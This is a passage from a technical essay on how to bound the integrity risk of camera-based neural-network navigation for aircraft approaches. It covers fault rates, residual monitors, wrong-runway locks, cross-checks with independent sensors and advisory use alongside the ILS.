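| 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,000 | 8.4 standard deviations | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 10,000 | 9.0 standard deviations | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.6 × 10⁻² | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 standard deviations | 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

A designer who knows about the higher rate can allow for it with a slightly larger protection level, at least for faults that the monitor can detect. A hundredfold increase in the rate raises the required residual, and with it the fault part of the protection level, by only 14 per cent. This assumes that errors are Gaussian out to more than four standard deviations, slightly further than Valentin and colleagues could check with their validation data. If the designer doesn't know about the higher rate, the monitor stays as it was and still misses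 one fault in a thousand. The risk from faults is then eight times the total budget at ten times the assumed rate, and eighty times the budget at a hundred times the rate.

The unmonitored part grows much faster because it depends on the square of the corner fault rate. Supplying attitude lets the monitor also cover pairs of faulty corners. But at the highest rate in the table, the probability that three or more corners fail together is still about 4 × 10⁻⁶, twenty times the stricter budget.

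Consistent faults are worse still. Thys and colleagues' fault hypothesis allows for a bias in several landmarks at once, so it includes wrong-runway locks, nearly all of which a residual test misses. Even if the test caught every other fault, the integrity claim would hold only if at most one vision fault in a thousand were consistent. If faults were ten times as common, the limit would be one in ten thousand.

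### Replies and their limits

GBAS engineers avoid needing a fault rate by assuming that the worst ionospheric front is always present. A camera system could do the same for a single misplaced corner. If one corner is assumed to be always faulty, the monitor can be allowed to miss only 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of dangerous faults, and the required residual rises to about 10.4 standard deviations. With attitude supplied, Bruvik and colleagues' vertical protection level would then rise from about 6 m to at most about 8.5 m, even with the stricter budget, which is still within the 10 m alert limit.

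Assuming the worst case removes the need for a probability, but it still requires a limit on the size of the error or on the number of faulty corners. This method fails for a wrong-runway lock. At San Francisco, assuming a permanent lock on the neighbouring runway would mean a lateral protection level of at least 229 m, so the camera would never be available.

**Comparing the camera with an independent sensor** is the best way to handle an incomplete fault list, because comparing positions works whatever caused the error. If the comparison catches 999 in 1,000 of the shared faults in the example above, their contribution falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is 5 per cent of the stricter budget.

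The other sensor has to be accurate, though. To catch a 10 m height error that reliably, with one false alarm in 100,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of the difference between the two heights can be at most about 1.3 m. A barometric altimeter can't normally meet this limit. García Crespillo and colleagues point out that airports round the reported pressure down to a whole hectopascal, which alone can shift the altitude by more than 8 m. Horizontally, the 40 m limit allows a standard deviation of about 5 m, which is easier to meet with satellite navigation.

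But satellite navigation may be unavailable when the check is needed. *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* proposes a camera for approaches on which satellite navigation or the ILS has failed. Without satellite navigation, the check can rely only on an earlier comparison or a drifting inertial position.

Thys and colleagues keep vision on a separate branch, using two parallel solutions to protect the satellite position from camera faults. They chose this design because adding the camera to a single combined filter could have tightened the integrity requirements on the satellite part. The separation doesn't make the camera solution any safer once that solution is in use.

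Because the crew can see that satellite navigation has failed, the rule used for WAAS forbids averaging the camera's risk over the approaches on which satellite navigation worked. With averaging, a shared camera fault with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would count as affecting only one approach in 100 million if satellite signals failed on one approach in a thousand, the continuity risk that Thys and colleagues allow them. Jamming also tends to affect a whole area, where every arriving aircraft could depend on its camera.

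**Restricting the ODD** to exclude parallel runways or low sun removes only the causes that engineers already know about. To reduce the shared faults in the example from 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, the restrictions would have to exclude nearly 99 per cent of them, and nobody can show that they do without knowing what causes the faults.

**A simpler safety net can correct a network's errors.** *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes one for simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A very large table already holds the correct advice for every combination of inputs, and a set of small networks compresses it. The researchers ran the networks on every entry and stored the entries the networks got wrong in a lookup table. On average, the networks reproduced 99.65 per cent of the horizontal system's entries and 97.77 per cent of the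 vertical system's. With the lookup table, the output is correct at every grid point in the original table.

No table lists the correct output for every possible camera image, and there are too many images to test them all. Even a 16-by-16 image made only of black and white pixels has about 10⁷⁷ possible versions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of tests can certify a large input space.

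Limiting the output is more practical, because a position has only three coordinates. Suppose the software keeps a separate inertial position that the camera never corrects, and rejects any camera position more than 20 m to the side of it. The lateral error is then at most 20 m plus the inertial error, whatever fault occurs. With a typical drift of half a metre per second, the total stays within the 40 m alert limit for about 40 seconds after satellite navigation fails. This bound needs no list of camera faults, but it does need a guaranteed limit on drift instead of a typical value. The 40 seconds cover only part of a 150-second approach, and the vertical limit of 10 to 15 m leaves much less room for error.

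Gathering service history is one way to support a claimed rate of wrong-runway locks. These are among the easiest faults to count, because on an ordinary flight the satellite position immediately exposes a 229 m error. If 1,000 airliners each carried a camera that only records and landed five times a day, they would make about 1.8 million approaches a year. Even if they recorded no faults, Walter and colleagues' formula would add one to the count, and the fleet would need nearly six years to support a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

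Retraining and differences between airports would also limit the value of that record. Small errors, such as a height error of a few metres in low sun, are much harder to detect in it.

### Claims that need no complete list

An integrity bound that states its assumptions is still valid when the fault space is undefined. Bruvik and colleagues can claim that the error will exceed the protection level without an alarm no more often than the budget allows, provided that at most one corner is faulty and the other errors are independent and Gaussian with the stated standard deviations. Apart from the linear approximation, this follows from the mathematics. It is enough to compare camera designs or to show how much supplying attitude helps. Turning it into a risk per approach requires establishing how often the assumptions fail.

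The evidence required also depends on what the navigation is used for. According to Walter and colleagues, US guidance classifies misleading information as a major failure in cruise or on a non-precision approach, and as hazardous on a precision approach. For a major failure, a developer may argue from similarity to a certified system with a good service history, but a hazardous failure requires a detailed safety analysis. Walter and colleagues therefore allow ARAIM to ignore wide GPS faults for horizontal navigation, where receivers have more than 20 years of certified use, but not for vertical guidance. The same distinction could eventually help a camera used for a less critical task, but no predecessor has a comparable service history yet.

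Cameras can be used as advisory systems sooner than as sole guides. Suppose the crew follows the ILS, and the camera's only function is to raise an alarm when it disagrees with the ILS. If the network finds the wrong runway, the crew gets a false alarm and goes around, but the ILS's integrity is unaffected. If the camera misses an ILS fault, the crew is no worse off than without it, provided that nobody relaxes another safeguard because the camera agrees with the ILS. A shared fault on one approach in 100,000 would rule out the camera as a sole guide, but as a cause of false alarms it would use at most an eighth of the 8 × 10⁻⁵ continuity risk that Thys and colleagues allow for causes outside the aircraft.
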